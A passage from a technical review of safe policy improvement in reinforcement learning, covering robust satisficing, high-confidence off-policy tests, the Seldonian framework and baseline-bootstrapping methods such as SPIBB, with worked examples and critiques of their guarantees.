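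$$\begin{aligned}\min_{u,\,k\ge 0}\quad &\sum_s w_s k_s\\ \text{subject to}\quad &\sum_a u(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,u(s',a')-d(s)\le k_s\,\ell(P,\hat P)\quad\text{for all } s \text{ and all } P,\\ &\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,u(s,a)\ge\tau.\end{aligned}$$

Here $d(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, the weights $w_s$ are normally all 1, and $\tau$ is the user's target return under the nominal model. The user doesn't need to choose an uncertainty set because the constraint covers every transition model. A lower $\tau$ allows smaller rates $k_s$.

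The constraints imply a guarantee on the return. Rewards are non-negative in this formulation, so the true value $V^\star(s)$ of each state under the policy is too. Multiplying each constraint by it and adding them all up gives

$$R(\pi,P^\star)\;\ge\;\tau-\ell(P^\star,\hat P)\sum_s k_s V^\star(s).$$

For the machine with a nominal $p$ of 0.02 and the highest feasible target, 14.49, the policy is to run at full speed and the rate $k$ for the running state is 6.88. At a true $p$ of 0.05, the distance is 0.06 and the formula allows a shortfall of $0.06\times 6.88\times 10.26=4.24$, which is exactly the actual shortfall. However, 10.26 is the true value, which the planner doesn't know. Replacing it with the largest possible value, 20, gives 8.26, the same as the general shortfall bound that already applies to a robust policy.

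The gain comes from choosing a policy with a small $k$. If the target is 13 instead and the baseline's transitions are treated as known, the best solution runs the machine at full speed about a third of the time, at random, and $k$ drops to 2.76. At $p=0.05$ this policy earns 11.15, which is 1.85 below its target and still 0.85 below the baseline. Running at full speed throughout falls 4.24 below its own target and 1.74 below the baseline. Turning the guarantee into a number still requires an upper limit on the distance between the nominal and true models, for which the data provide the same confidence radius as before. If that limit is slightly too low, the guarantee is only slightly wrong, and a small $k$ keeps the error down.

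Ruan and colleagues tested the method on RiverSwim by computing policies from the true model and then running them on 1,000 randomly contaminated ones. They report the return that each method predicted and the median difference between actual and predicted returns. Adding the two together gives the median return itself:

| Method and setting | Predicted return | Median return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | 58.6 | 54.2 |
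| Robust satisficing, target at 90% of the optimum | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Robust satisficing, target at 80% | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Robust MDP, radius 0.3 | 38.6 | 54.2 |
| Robust MDP, radius 0.6 | 27.2 | 54.2 |
| Robust MDP, radius 1.5 | 11.3 | 54.3 |

The medians are almost the same throughout, with the robust MDPs doing slightly better than the satisficing policies. But a user of robust satisficing can ask for 90 percent of the optimum and typically get it, whereas the robust value at radius 1.5 is almost no guide to the 54.3 that follows. This predictability is useful for planning a budget, but it isn't evidence that the satisficing policy itself performs better, at least in the median. In a separate test where the methods had to learn from small samples, Ruan and colleagues found that robust satisficing had better averages and better lower percentiles in most cases.

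They also compare the methods under heavier contamination, with radii of 0.05 and 0.1 for the robust MDPs. Nearly half of the robust returns, and in some cases most of them, fell below the predicted value, while robust satisficing with targets of 80 and 85 percent usually reached its targets. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a true model outside the uncertainty set, and it shows that robust predictions often fail there. It is less convincing as a comparison of the methods, because such small radii give predictions not far below the ordinary optimum. Those predictions are probably higher than the satisficing targets, and so harder to reach. Comparing the methods at equal predicted returns would show how much of the difference is due to the policy and how much to the lower target.

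The method takes longer to compute than a robust MDP with standard software. With 17 states and 17 actions, a commercial solver took about 552 seconds, against 9 seconds for a robust MDP, though the specialised algorithms of Ruan and colleagues cut the method's time to between 3 and 9 seconds. *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2023) later applied the principle to a learner that repeatedly picks inputs to an unknown function when the surrounding conditions follow a different distribution from the one it assumed.

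## High-confidence policy improvement: tests that rest on approximations

Testing a candidate policy on logged data avoids uncertainty sets but relies on a lower bound on the candidate's return. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives three ways to compute that bound, two of which are approximate.

The user supplies trajectories (each a record of the states, actions and rewards of one run under an old policy), a failure probability $\delta$ and a minimum acceptable return $\rho_-$, normally that of the baseline policy. The algorithm then takes four steps:

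1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search for a single candidate policy, using only the training set.
3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's return, at confidence $1-\delta$, using only the test set.
4. If the bound is at least $\rho_-$, return the candidate. Otherwise return "no solution found", and the baseline stays in use.

A poor search in step 2 may keep the algorithm from finding an improvement, but it can't make the algorithm unsafe, because safety depends entirely on the bound in step 3.

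### Importance weights

The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities, which depend on the policy, and transition probabilities, which don't. Dividing its probability under the candidate $\pi$ by its probability under the logged policy $\pi_B$ therefore cancels every transition probability and leaves the importance weight

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_B(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

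Multiplying each trajectory's return by its weight and averaging gives an unbiased estimate of the candidate's return.

Take the machine with two speeds, and suppose that the logged policy chose full speed with probability 0.2 at every step, while the candidate would choose it with probability 0.6. A two-step trajectory at full and then reduced speed has the weight $(0.6/0.2)\times(0.4/0.8)=3\times 0.5=1.5$. The rewards are 1 and 0.6. Thomas and colleagues rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, which here means dividing by 2, so the return is 0.8 and the weighted return is 1.2. Leaving breakdowns aside, the possible trajectories are:

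| Speeds | Share of the log | Weight | Return | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, full | 0.04 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| One of each | 0.32 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Reduced, reduced | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

The average weighted return is $0.36+0.384+0.096=0.84$. Running the candidate would give the same figure, since $0.6\times 1+0.4\times 0.6=0.84$.

The estimate is right on average, but 43 percent of it comes from the 4 percent of trajectories that ran at full speed twice. A log of 50 trajectories has a 13 percent chance of containing none of these, and the estimate is then typically about 0.5. Longer trajectories make this much worse because the largest weight triples with every step, reaching 3.5 billion after 20 steps.

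### Three lower bounds

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, met the same problem in mountain car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With trajectories of 20 steps, the largest possible weighted return was more than a billion. The largest among 100,000 trajectories was about 316, and the average was 0.191. Here are the 95 percent lower bounds that four inequalities gave on these data:

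| Inequality | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 |

No return can be below 0, so the two negative lower bounds give no information. Both inequalities subtract an amount proportional to the largest possible value, even if values near it never occur.

The inequality of Thomas and colleagues gets around this by cutting down every weighted return above a threshold $c$ to $c$ itself. This can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of the cut values is also a lower bound on the true return. If $X_i$ is the weighted return of trajectory $i$, $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the $Y_i$ in the sample, the bound is

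$$\bar Y-s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

A small threshold $c$ discards much of the return, but a large one inflates the last term. The inequality holds only if $c$ is fixed in advance, so the algorithm picks $c$ using a twentieth of the data and computes the bound from the rest. In the mountain car example, the best $c$ was about 100, which makes the last term only 0.009.

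Student's t-test gives a simpler bound, $\bar X-t\,s_X/\sqrt n$, where $s_X$ is the standard deviation of the uncut $X_i$ and $t$ is about 1.64 for large samples and $\delta=0.05$. It assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is true only in the limit of infinite data. The corresponding multiplier in the concentration inequality is 2.72, so that inequality would need about 2.7 times as many trajectories to match the t-test's margin, even without its last term and the loss from cutting.

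The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, or BCa, estimates the distribution of the sample mean instead of assuming its shape. It draws 2,000 new samples of the same size from the data, with replacement, and computes the mean of each. A plain bootstrap would take the 5th percentile of these means as the 95 percent lower bound. BCa moves the percentile to correct for bias and skewness. It assumes that the resampled means vary around the sample mean much as the sample mean varies around the truth. (Some other methods apply a bootstrap to learned transition models, which adds whatever error the model class brings.)

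### "Safe" and "semi-safe"

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm safe if the probability that it returns a policy worse than $\rho_-$ is at most $\delta$, assuming only that the environment is a partially observable MDP (one whose state the policy may see only in part). Their algorithm meets this definition when it uses the concentration inequality. It is "semi-safe" when it uses the t-test or BCa, meaning that its safety depends on one further assumption that is false but reasonable.

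"High Confidence Policy Improvement" defends the approximations on the grounds that medical researchers routinely rely on BCa, and that assuming a normal sample mean may be a minor error compared with assuming that a real application is exactly a partially observable MDP. The first error may well be smaller, but it doesn't cancel the second, and a user who makes both has less reason to trust the 95 percent confidence level.

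They tested how often each bound fails by drawing samples from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, whose true mean is 100. Sample sizes ranged from 20 to 2,000, with 100,000 trials and a target error rate of 5 percent. The concentration inequality never produced a bound above the true mean. The t-test's error rate was below 5 percent with small samples and approached 5 percent as they grew, while BCa's stayed around 5 percent throughout. Thomas (2015), in the doctoral dissertation *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test with a million trials and samples as small as 5, and found that BCa's error rate was above 5 percent, though mostly close to it.

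Thomas and colleagues chose this distribution because it has a heavy upper tail like that of importance-weighted returns, but the resemblance is loose. The largest of 100,000 draws from it is typically about seven times the mean, whereas the largest weighted return in the mountain car data was over 1,600 times the mean.

The direction of the tail matters more. When rare values are very large, most samples contain too few of them, so the estimated mean is too low and a lower bound is conservative. Rare, very low values have the opposite effect. Suppose the candidate is close enough to the logged policy that all weights are near 1, and that its return is 1 except for a 2 percent chance of a breakdown that makes it 0. The true mean is 0.98. But 36 percent of samples of 50 trajectories contain no breakdown, and for these the standard deviation is zero and the t-test gives a lower bound of 1.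 Resampling doesn't help, because resampling 50 identical returns always gives the same sample. With 200 trajectories the t-test is still wrong about 9 percent of the time. For 50 trajectories without a breakdown, the concentration inequality gives a lower bound of about 0.8, which is conservative but correct, because its last term allows for low returns missing from the sample.

This is the same problem as with uncertainty sets that leave out unobserved outcomes, and the gamma test could not reveal it. A user who worries mainly about rare catastrophes should probably not use the approximate bounds unless the log is long enough to contain several of them.

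In the dissertation, Thomas also measured a different kind of failure, using BCa with weighted importance sampling. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories, which makes the estimate much less noisy but biased. With a single trajectory the weight cancels, leaving the plain return under the logged policy, and with a few trajectories the estimate is still pulled towards that policy's performance. On a gridworld where the new policy was worse than the logged one, the error rate was far above 5 percent until there was more data.

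Thomas calls this concerning but "not damning", since a bound that drifts towards the logged policy's return will seldom exceed it and make a worse policy look like an improvement. The error rate returned to a reasonable level when only bounds above the better of the two policies' returns were counted as errors. This argument holds if $\rho_-$ is the logged policy's return. A user who would accept some loss and sets $\rho_-$ lower loses this protection, because a bound near the logged policy's return then passes the test easily.

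### One test for one candidate

A bound from importance sampling holds only for one policy chosen independently of the data, whereas the robust guarantee covers every policy at once. If an algorithm tests two bad policies on the same data and returns either one that passes, its error probability can be as high as $2\delta$. With 20 bad policies and independent tests at $\delta=0.05$, it could reach 64 percent. Searching through thousands of policies is an extreme case of this multiple-comparisons problem. In preliminary experiments for the dissertation, choosing and testing a policy on the same data gave error rates that Thomas describes as significantly too large.

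Splitting the data solves this because the test set is used only once, to test one candidate. However, it leaves only a fifth of the trajectories for the search. To find a policy that should pass the test, the search predicts each policy's lower bound for a sample as large as the test set. Among policies with a predicted bound of at least $\rho_-$, it chooses the one with the highest estimated return. If there are none, it chooses the one with the highest predicted bound.

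With few trajectories, the search tends to find a policy that looks excellent on the training set but fails the test. Thomas and colleagues limit this by mixing the candidate with the initial policy. If the mixture is half and half and the initial policy takes some action with probability 0.4, the mixed policy must take it with probability between 0.2 and 0.7. They choose the proportion by cross-validation on the training set. In mountain car, this reduced the number of trajectories needed for an improvement with the concentration inequality from 900 to 400.

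*SNPL* (2025) chooses the policy with an algorithm that is stable in a sense related to differential privacy, so the choice depends little on any one record. The same data can then be used both to learn the policy and to test it validly.

Even a correct test gives a weaker assurance than users may think. Suppose 1,000 teams each test a candidate policy, and 100 of the candidates are real improvements, half of which pass. If the other 900 are worse than the baseline and pass at the maximum rate of 5 percent, 45 bad policies pass along with 50 good ones. Nearly half of the deployed policies are then bad, even though every team ran a safe algorithm. The 5 percent limit applies to all runs, including those that return no policy, so a returned policy can be much less than 95 percent likely to be good. Thomas dropped the name "high confidence policy improvement" in the dissertation because it suggested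 more than the method delivers.

### Repeated rounds and the erratum

Most users would want to keep improving a policy after the first success, so Daedalus runs the algorithm repeatedly. Before each run, it collects a batch of trajectories with the best policy accepted so far and adds a fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set. Whenever it accepts a new policy, it empties the test set.

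In each round, the probability of accepting a policy worse than $\rho_-$ is at most $\delta$, so the probability of doing so at least once in $k$ rounds is at most $\min\{1,k\delta\}$. The 2015 paper printed this second bound as $\min\{1,2\delta\}$, which at $\delta=0.05$ would limit the risk to 10 percent however long the algorithm ran. Thomas (2017) corrected it in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, after Dohyun P. Kim pointed out the error. The dissertation already had the right formula.

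At $\delta=0.05$, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and is uninformative from then on. The published experiments came close to this point. The mountain car experiment ran to 900 trajectories in batches of 50, so it had 18 rounds and a bound of 90 percent, whereas the misprinted formula gives 10 percent. The gridworld experiment had 14 rounds and a bound of 70 percent.

The true risk may be lower, because adding up the rounds' probabilities ignores any overlap between mistakes. If rounds were independent, the risk after 20 rounds would be at most $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent. But the rounds share training data, and Thomas notes that nobody had shown whether this smaller bound holds.

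A user who wants a total risk of 5 percent over 20 rounds can run each test at $\delta=0.0025$. With the concentration inequality, this takes about 80 percent more trajectories than a test at $\delta=0.05$ for the same margin, which seems reasonable. The approximate bounds are harder to trust at that level. With 2,000 resamples, a plain bootstrap bound at $\delta=0.0025$ is the fifth-smallest resampled mean, so it depends on the far lower tail, which resampling estimates worst.

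The experiments also used a variant, Daedalus2, which never empties the test set. Old test results then influence which policy collects the next batch of data, that batch influences the next candidate policy, and the candidate is tested on the old data again. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the independence the bound needs, and that their analysis covers only Daedalus. They still recommend Daedalus2 because they expect the bias to be small and the benefit of a growing test set to be much larger. With the concentration inequality, Daedalus2 keeps its guarantee until the first change of policy, after which even this "safe" version is an approximation.

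### What happened in the experiments

Thomas and colleagues first ran the one-round algorithm on mountain car, with 100 trials for each amount of data. With 50 trajectories, the version that used the concentration inequality never changed the policy. It produced improvements with 900 trajectories, but the t-test version needed fewer to do so, and the BCa version needed the fewest. With 5,000 trajectories, all three versions found an optimal policy.

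They then ran Daedalus2 on a 4-by-4 gridworld, on mountain car and on a digital marketing problem in which a policy chooses advertisements for visitors to a website. The target error rate was 5 percent throughout:

| Problem | Trajectories per run | Runs | Bad policies declared safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | up to 1,400 | 100 | none |
| Mountain car | up to 900 | 100 | below 0.6% |
| Digital marketing | up to 3,000 | 10 | none |

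BCa again needed the least data, sometimes only 50 trajectories, and the concentration inequality needed the most. After 200 trajectories of mountain car with the t-test or BCa, the repeated procedure reached a mean normalised return between 0.7 and 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for a single round. Repetition helped because each accepted policy collects data from better parts of the problem.

The low error rates are encouraging, but less conclusive than they look. None of the ten marketing runs produced a mistake, but the true error rate could still be as high as about one run in four. In mountain car, one bad run in 100 would be 1 percent, so the figure of 0.6 percent presumably counts individual tests. With 18 tests per run, as many as one run in ten could have produced a bad policy. In addition, $\rho_-$ was an estimate of the initial policy's return, and the guarantee does not account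 for error in that estimate. If the estimate is too low, a policy worse than the initial one can pass without violating the guarantee.

The marketing results come from a simulator. Thomas and colleagues describe the application as using real data from a Fortune 20 company, but it uses those data only indirectly. They explain in the companion paper that Adobe fitted a simulator to records from a company's website, and the simulator then produced the trajectories and scored the policies. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* uses an almost identical setup with records from another company. The simulated visitors don't change their habits between the test and the deployment, and the logged action probabilities are exactly right. The experiment therefore tests the statistics under favourable conditions, much as the Frozen Lake experiments tested robust planners whose uncertainty sets contained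 the true MDP.

The amount of data needed varies widely between settings. In the companion paper's marketing problem, visitors clicked on about 0.4 percent of occasions, and the new policy was about 12 percent better than the old one. Confirming an improvement with 95 percent confidence took 2 million trajectories of 20 steps. In the dissertation, 100,000 trajectories of 10 steps were enough for a policy that was about 15 percent better, using another company's data and a better form of importance sampling.

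### What the test needs

Because the transition probabilities cancel, the method needs no transition model, and the state can be partly hidden as long as the policy chooses actions using only what the log records. This is an advantage over methods that fit a model to observations as if they were complete states.

The logged policy's action probabilities, however, have to be right. Suppose the machine's log gives the probability of full speed as 0.2 when it was really 0.3. Each full-speed step then gets a weight of 3 instead of 2, and the average weighted return over two steps comes to 1.39, although no return can exceed 1. More data would only increase the algorithm's confidence in this figure. A simple check would catch the mistake here, because correct weights average 1 and these average 1.56. Such errors are likely when the probabilities are estimates, especially when the people who made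 the decisions used information missing from the records, as doctors treating sepsis do.

An action that the logged policy never takes is less dangerous. If the machine always ran at reduced speed, every trajectory in the log has weight zero for a candidate that always runs at full speed, so the estimated return is 0 and the algorithm finds no solution. In general, missing trajectories can only lower the estimate, because returns are never negative after rescaling. Thomas and colleagues use this to show that the concentration inequality still gives a valid lower bound. This test would have kept the machine at reduced speed, whereas the planner in the earlier example, whose uncertainty set was too small, switched to full speed and lost money.

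The environment must also stay the same from one trajectory to the next. A partially observable MDP can represent change within a trajectory, by treating the season or a visitor's mood as part of the hidden state, but it can't represent change between the logged trajectories and the future ones. Thomas and colleagues warn that if the model doesn't fit exactly, "our probabilistic guarantees are only approximate", and they mention that companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day for this reason. The concentration inequality doesn't protect against such change, because it bounds the return the candidate would have had in the environment that produced the log. If breakdowns have since become more common, a valid bound on the old return can be far above the new return.

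Another difficulty is that Daedalus tries other actions less often as repeated improvement makes its policy nearly deterministic. If the environment then changes, the log may hold little evidence about which alternative is now better. Thomas suggests keeping the policy somewhat random in such problems. Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues later studied evaluation under drift in *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*, again with digital marketing as the application. Experiments with a recommender and an insulin controller have since measured how tests fail when the environment changes.

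### The Seldonian framework

In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, generalised the candidate-and-test procedure to other kinds of machine learning. They named the framework after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a function $g$ that is positive when a solution behaves in an undesirable way, and the designer must supply an algorithm $a$ that satisfies

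$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $D$ is the data and the only source of randomness. Returning "no solution found" counts as acceptable. The 2015 algorithm is the special case in which $g$ is $\rho_-$ minus the policy's return. "Quasi-Seldonian" replaces "semi-safe" as the word for algorithms that rely on reasonable but false assumptions, such as a normally distributed mean.

The generalisation matters because users often want to prevent behaviour other than a low return. In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams. Standard methods overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's. Two versions of the new algorithm kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 of each other, with approximately 95 percent probability. In another experiment, an algorithm adjusted insulin doses for a simulated diabetic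 patient, with a limit on low blood sugar. In 200 trials it never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common, whereas a standard algorithm, which only penalised low blood sugar, often did. The supplement calls the insulin algorithm quasi-Seldonian, so those results, too, rest on an approximation.

Recent work keeps the same structure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies it to language models. The method trains a candidate model on one part of the data, uses the other part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's unsafe behaviour, and returns no solution if the bound is too high. *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) considers when a policy learned from a fixed dataset is ready to deploy. *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* proposes a framework for limiting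 the chance that such a policy performs below a baseline.

All these tests assume that the records are accurate. Ozisik and Thomas (2020) showed in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that corrupting even a few records can make some of the methods fail.

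## Baseline bootstrapping: thresholds used in practice and a proof that failed

The candidate-and-test procedure accepts or rejects a new policy as a whole. If the policy is clearly better than the baseline in most states but risky in a few, the user must either accept the risk or give up the improvement. Maximising the worst-case improvement over the baseline avoids this choice, because the resulting policy can depart from the baseline where the model is accurate and copy it elsewhere. Petrik and colleagues call this minimising robust baseline regret.

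Petrik and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard even for one fixed new policy, since a fast algorithm for it would also decide whether a logical formula can be satisfied. The difficulty arises because nature must choose a single model that is bad for the new policy and good for the baseline, so it cannot treat each state and action separately, as it does in ordinary robust planning with a rectangular set. A transition that both policies use affects both returns, and whether changing it helps nature depends on how often each policy reaches it, which in turn depends on nature's choices everywhere else.

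The best policy may also have to choose actions at random. In one of their examples, action 1 earns 3 under the first model and 1 under the second, action 2 earns 2 under both, and the baseline earns 2 under the first and 1 under the second. Each action beats the baseline by 1 under one model and equals it under the other, so neither guarantees an improvement. Choosing each action with probability 0.5 guarantees an expected improvement of 0.5 under either model.

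If the baseline's transitions are known exactly, its return is a constant and the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP. This is why the approximation of Petrik and colleagues sets the error to zero for the baseline's actions. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, point out that this sets every error to zero if the baseline takes every action now and then, as it does in all their experiments. The method then becomes ordinary planning with the estimated model.

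### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

SPIBB, the algorithm of Laroche and colleagues, avoids the hard problem by considering only policies that copy the baseline on rare state-action pairs, those with at most $N_\wedge$ visits. In each state, it gives every rare action its baseline probability and gives the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value. It then recomputes the action values under the estimated model $\hat P$ and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. The result is the best such policy under $\hat P$, and computing it takes about as long as ordinary planning.

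Suppose the baseline runs the two-speed machine at full speed 20 percent of the time, and let $N_\wedge=7$. If 5 of the 30 steps in the log are at full speed, that action counts as rare and keeps its probability of 0.2. The other 0.8 has to go to a well-observed action, and reduced speed is the only one, so the policy stays the same as the baseline. The same happens whenever there are only two actions and one of them is rare.

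In a log of 60 steps, 12 of them at full speed, both actions pass the threshold of 7, so the algorithm can choose either one. If the true breakdown probability is 0.05, there is a 54 percent chance that none of the 12 full-speed steps ended in a breakdown. Full speed then appears to be worth 20, and the algorithm switches to it permanently, but full speed actually earns 10.26, less than the baseline's 11.43. In the other 46 percent of cases, the algorithm settles on reduced speed and earns 12. A threshold of 7 therefore gives little protection against a failure that happens on average once in 20 full-speed steps.

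Laroche and colleagues also propose a variant that may lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. They illustrate the difference with four actions, two of them rare:

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Rare? | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | yes | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | no | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |

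Action 4 looks best, but neither version may use it more often, because its estimate comes from too few visits. The variant drops action 1, which looks worst. The variant has no safety theorem, but in most of the experiments it was safer and performed better than the version that has one.

The theorem for SPIBB states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(\hat\pi,P^\star)-R(\pi_B,P^\star)\;\ge\;\big[R(\hat\pi,\hat P)-R(\pi_B,\hat P)\big]-\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2SA\,2^S}{\delta}},$$

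where $V_{\max}$ is a limit on the absolute value of any return. The bracket is the improvement under the estimated model. It is never negative, because the baseline itself is one of the policies the algorithm may choose. The last term is the allowed loss, and its square root is the familiar L1 radius for a pair with $N_\wedge$ visits.

The proof treats each stretch of copied actions as part of one longer step, leaving only decisions between well-observed actions. Errors within the radius $\epsilon$ can distort the new policy's value by at most $2\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and the baseline's by the same amount. Adding the two bounds gives the factor 4. Laroche and colleagues suspect that the factor could be 2, but they have not proved it.

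Since the longer steps follow the baseline, the proof holds only if the baseline produced the data. Laroche and colleagues also tried data from a uniformly random policy. SPIBB still outperformed the other methods, but it was no longer completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and there were at most 20 trajectories.

### Two million visits or seven

Wet Chicken is a standard test problem in which a boater tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over it. The river is a grid of 25 positions, and the reward at each step rises from 0 to 4 as the boat nears the waterfall. Going over returns the boat to the start. The five actions are drifting, paddling back gently, paddling back hard, moving left and moving right. The current is stronger on one side of the river, and the turbulence is stronger on the other.

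Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, used this problem to check how much data the theorem needs. Their baseline acts at random 10 percent of the time and otherwise heads for the middle of the river and paddles back hard once there. It scores 29.8, compared with 20.7 for a fully random policy and 43.1 for the optimal policy.

Suppose the user will accept a loss of at most 8 with $\delta=0.05$. Solving the theorem's last term for the threshold gives

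$$N_\wedge=\frac{32V_{\max}^2}{8^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2SA\,2^S}{\delta}.$$

With $V_{\max}=20$ and $\gamma=0.95$, the fraction is 80,000 and the logarithm is 25.85, so the threshold is about 2.07 million visits. Scholl and colleagues report 1,832,114, the value for $\delta=0.95$, so they seem to have used the confidence level instead of the failure probability. Their conclusion that the threshold is unusable still holds. Their baseline takes each action it doesn't prefer with probability 0.02, so recording such an action 2.07 million times in one state requires about 103 million visits to that state.

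The thresholds that performed best in their experiments were 7 on Wet Chicken and 10 on randomly generated MDPs. With $N_\wedge=7$, the theorem allows a loss of about 4,348 relative to the baseline. Returns lie between 0 and 80 and the baseline earns 29.8, so no policy can lose more than 29.8, and the guarantee is empty until the threshold reaches about 149,000. At 7 visits the L1 radius is 2.72, so the uncertainty set contains the true MDP only because it contains every model. On the random MDPs, where no return exceeds 1, a threshold of 10 allows a loss of about 236.

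In practice, then, $N_\wedge$ is a tuning parameter, and Laroche and colleagues treat it as one. Scholl and colleagues found their values by grid search on the benchmarks themselves. Someone with a single dataset and no simulator can't do that and would have to guess or borrow a value from another problem.

Small thresholds still help because they guard against rarely tried actions that look good by luck, a benefit the theorem doesn't capture. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each setting on a 25-state grid where the baseline earns 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Ordinary planning with the estimated model improved on the baseline on average, but the mean of its worst 1 percent of runs was far below the baseline for some datasets, even quite large ones. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even a large log contained them only once or twice. One lucky outcome can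 make such an action look excellent, and a planner that maximizes estimated value will choose it. A threshold of 7 or 10 removes these cases. In that experiment, SPIBB was safe apart from a slight exception with low thresholds and 10 trajectories. A threshold of 20 was safe and still nearly optimal on large datasets.

The competing methods fared worse on the same grid. Robust planning learned to stay in the centre, where records were most plentiful, and ignored the goal. No robust policy ever passed the safety test against the baseline, so Laroche and colleagues reported what the rejected policies earned. The importance-sampling test of Thomas and colleagues was nearly safe, but the best setting they found for it was $\delta=0.9$, which tolerates failure nine times out of ten. On random MDPs with a very good baseline, the SPIBB algorithms were the only ones that stayed safe in the worst 1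 percent of runs. (A version for neural networks, SPIBB-DQN, replaces the visit counts with a measure of similarity to recorded states.)

### Soft bootstrapping and the assumption behind it

A threshold treats 7 visits and 8 visits as completely different. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with a budget. Each pair has an error term $e(s,a)$, which is the radius from the SPIBB theorem with the pair's own number of visits $N(s,a)$ in place of $N_\wedge$. In every state, the new policy has to satisfy

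$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_B(a\mid s)\big|\;\le\;\varepsilon.$$

Changing an action's probability uses more of the budget when the action has fewer records. For the machine with 5 records at full speed and 25 at reduced speed, the error terms at $\delta=0.05$ are 1.61 and 0.72. Shifting probability $m$ from one speed to the other uses $2.33m$ of the budget, so a budget of 0.5 allows a shift of 0.21, which can raise the probability of full speed from 20 to 41 percent. SPIBB with a threshold of 7 could not have changed the policy.

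The method, Soft-SPIBB, has an exact version, which solves a linear program in each state, and a faster approximate version. The approximate version moves probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the action with the largest gain per unit of error, until the error budget is used up.

Nadjahi and colleagues described the method as provably safe, under one assumption about how uncertainty spreads. There has to be a constant $\kappa<1/\gamma$ such that, for every state and action,

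$$\sum_{s',a'}P^\star(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi_B(a'\mid s')\,e(s',a')\;\le\;\kappa\,e(s,a).$$

In words, the average error term one step later is at most $\kappa$ times the present one. At $\gamma=0.95$ it may grow by at most about 5 percent per step. The proof needs this because it adds up errors along the whole future. An error $t$ steps ahead has the weight $\gamma^t$, and if errors grow by a factor of at most $\kappa$ per step, the total is at most

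$$e(s,a)\,\big(1+\kappa\gamma+(\kappa\gamma)^2+\dots\big)=\frac{e(s,a)}{1-\kappa\gamma}.$$

Once $\kappa\gamma$ reaches 1, the sum is infinite and the bound disappears.

Scholl and colleagues found a simple environment that violates the assumption. A hub state has one action, which leads with equal probability to one of $n$ final states. The final states are reached only from the hub, so their visit counts add up to the hub's. If the hub has 100 visits, split evenly over four final states, each final state has 25. The error term is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. For $\delta=0.05$, it doubles from 0.42 at the hub to 0.84 at each final state, but the assumption allows it to grow only by a factor of 1.05.

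More data doesn't help, because the factor is still 2 when a hundred million visits are split evenly among four successors. An uneven split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 visits raises it to 2.2. With $n$ successors, the error grows by a factor of at least $\sqrt n$, so two successors are enough to break the assumption for any discount factor above 0.71.

Branching actions have the same effect as branching transitions. If a state-action pair always leads to the same new state, and the baseline there chooses evenly among four actions, each action gets a quarter of the visits and the error term doubles again. The assumption can hold where paths merge, because the shared state gets visits from all of them. But it has to hold for every pair, and most environments have some place where paths divide. Scholl and colleagues searched the random MDPs that Nadjahi and colleagues had used and found no baseline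 and dataset that satisfied the assumption everywhere for any discount factor above 0.6, while experiments in this literature mostly use 0.95.

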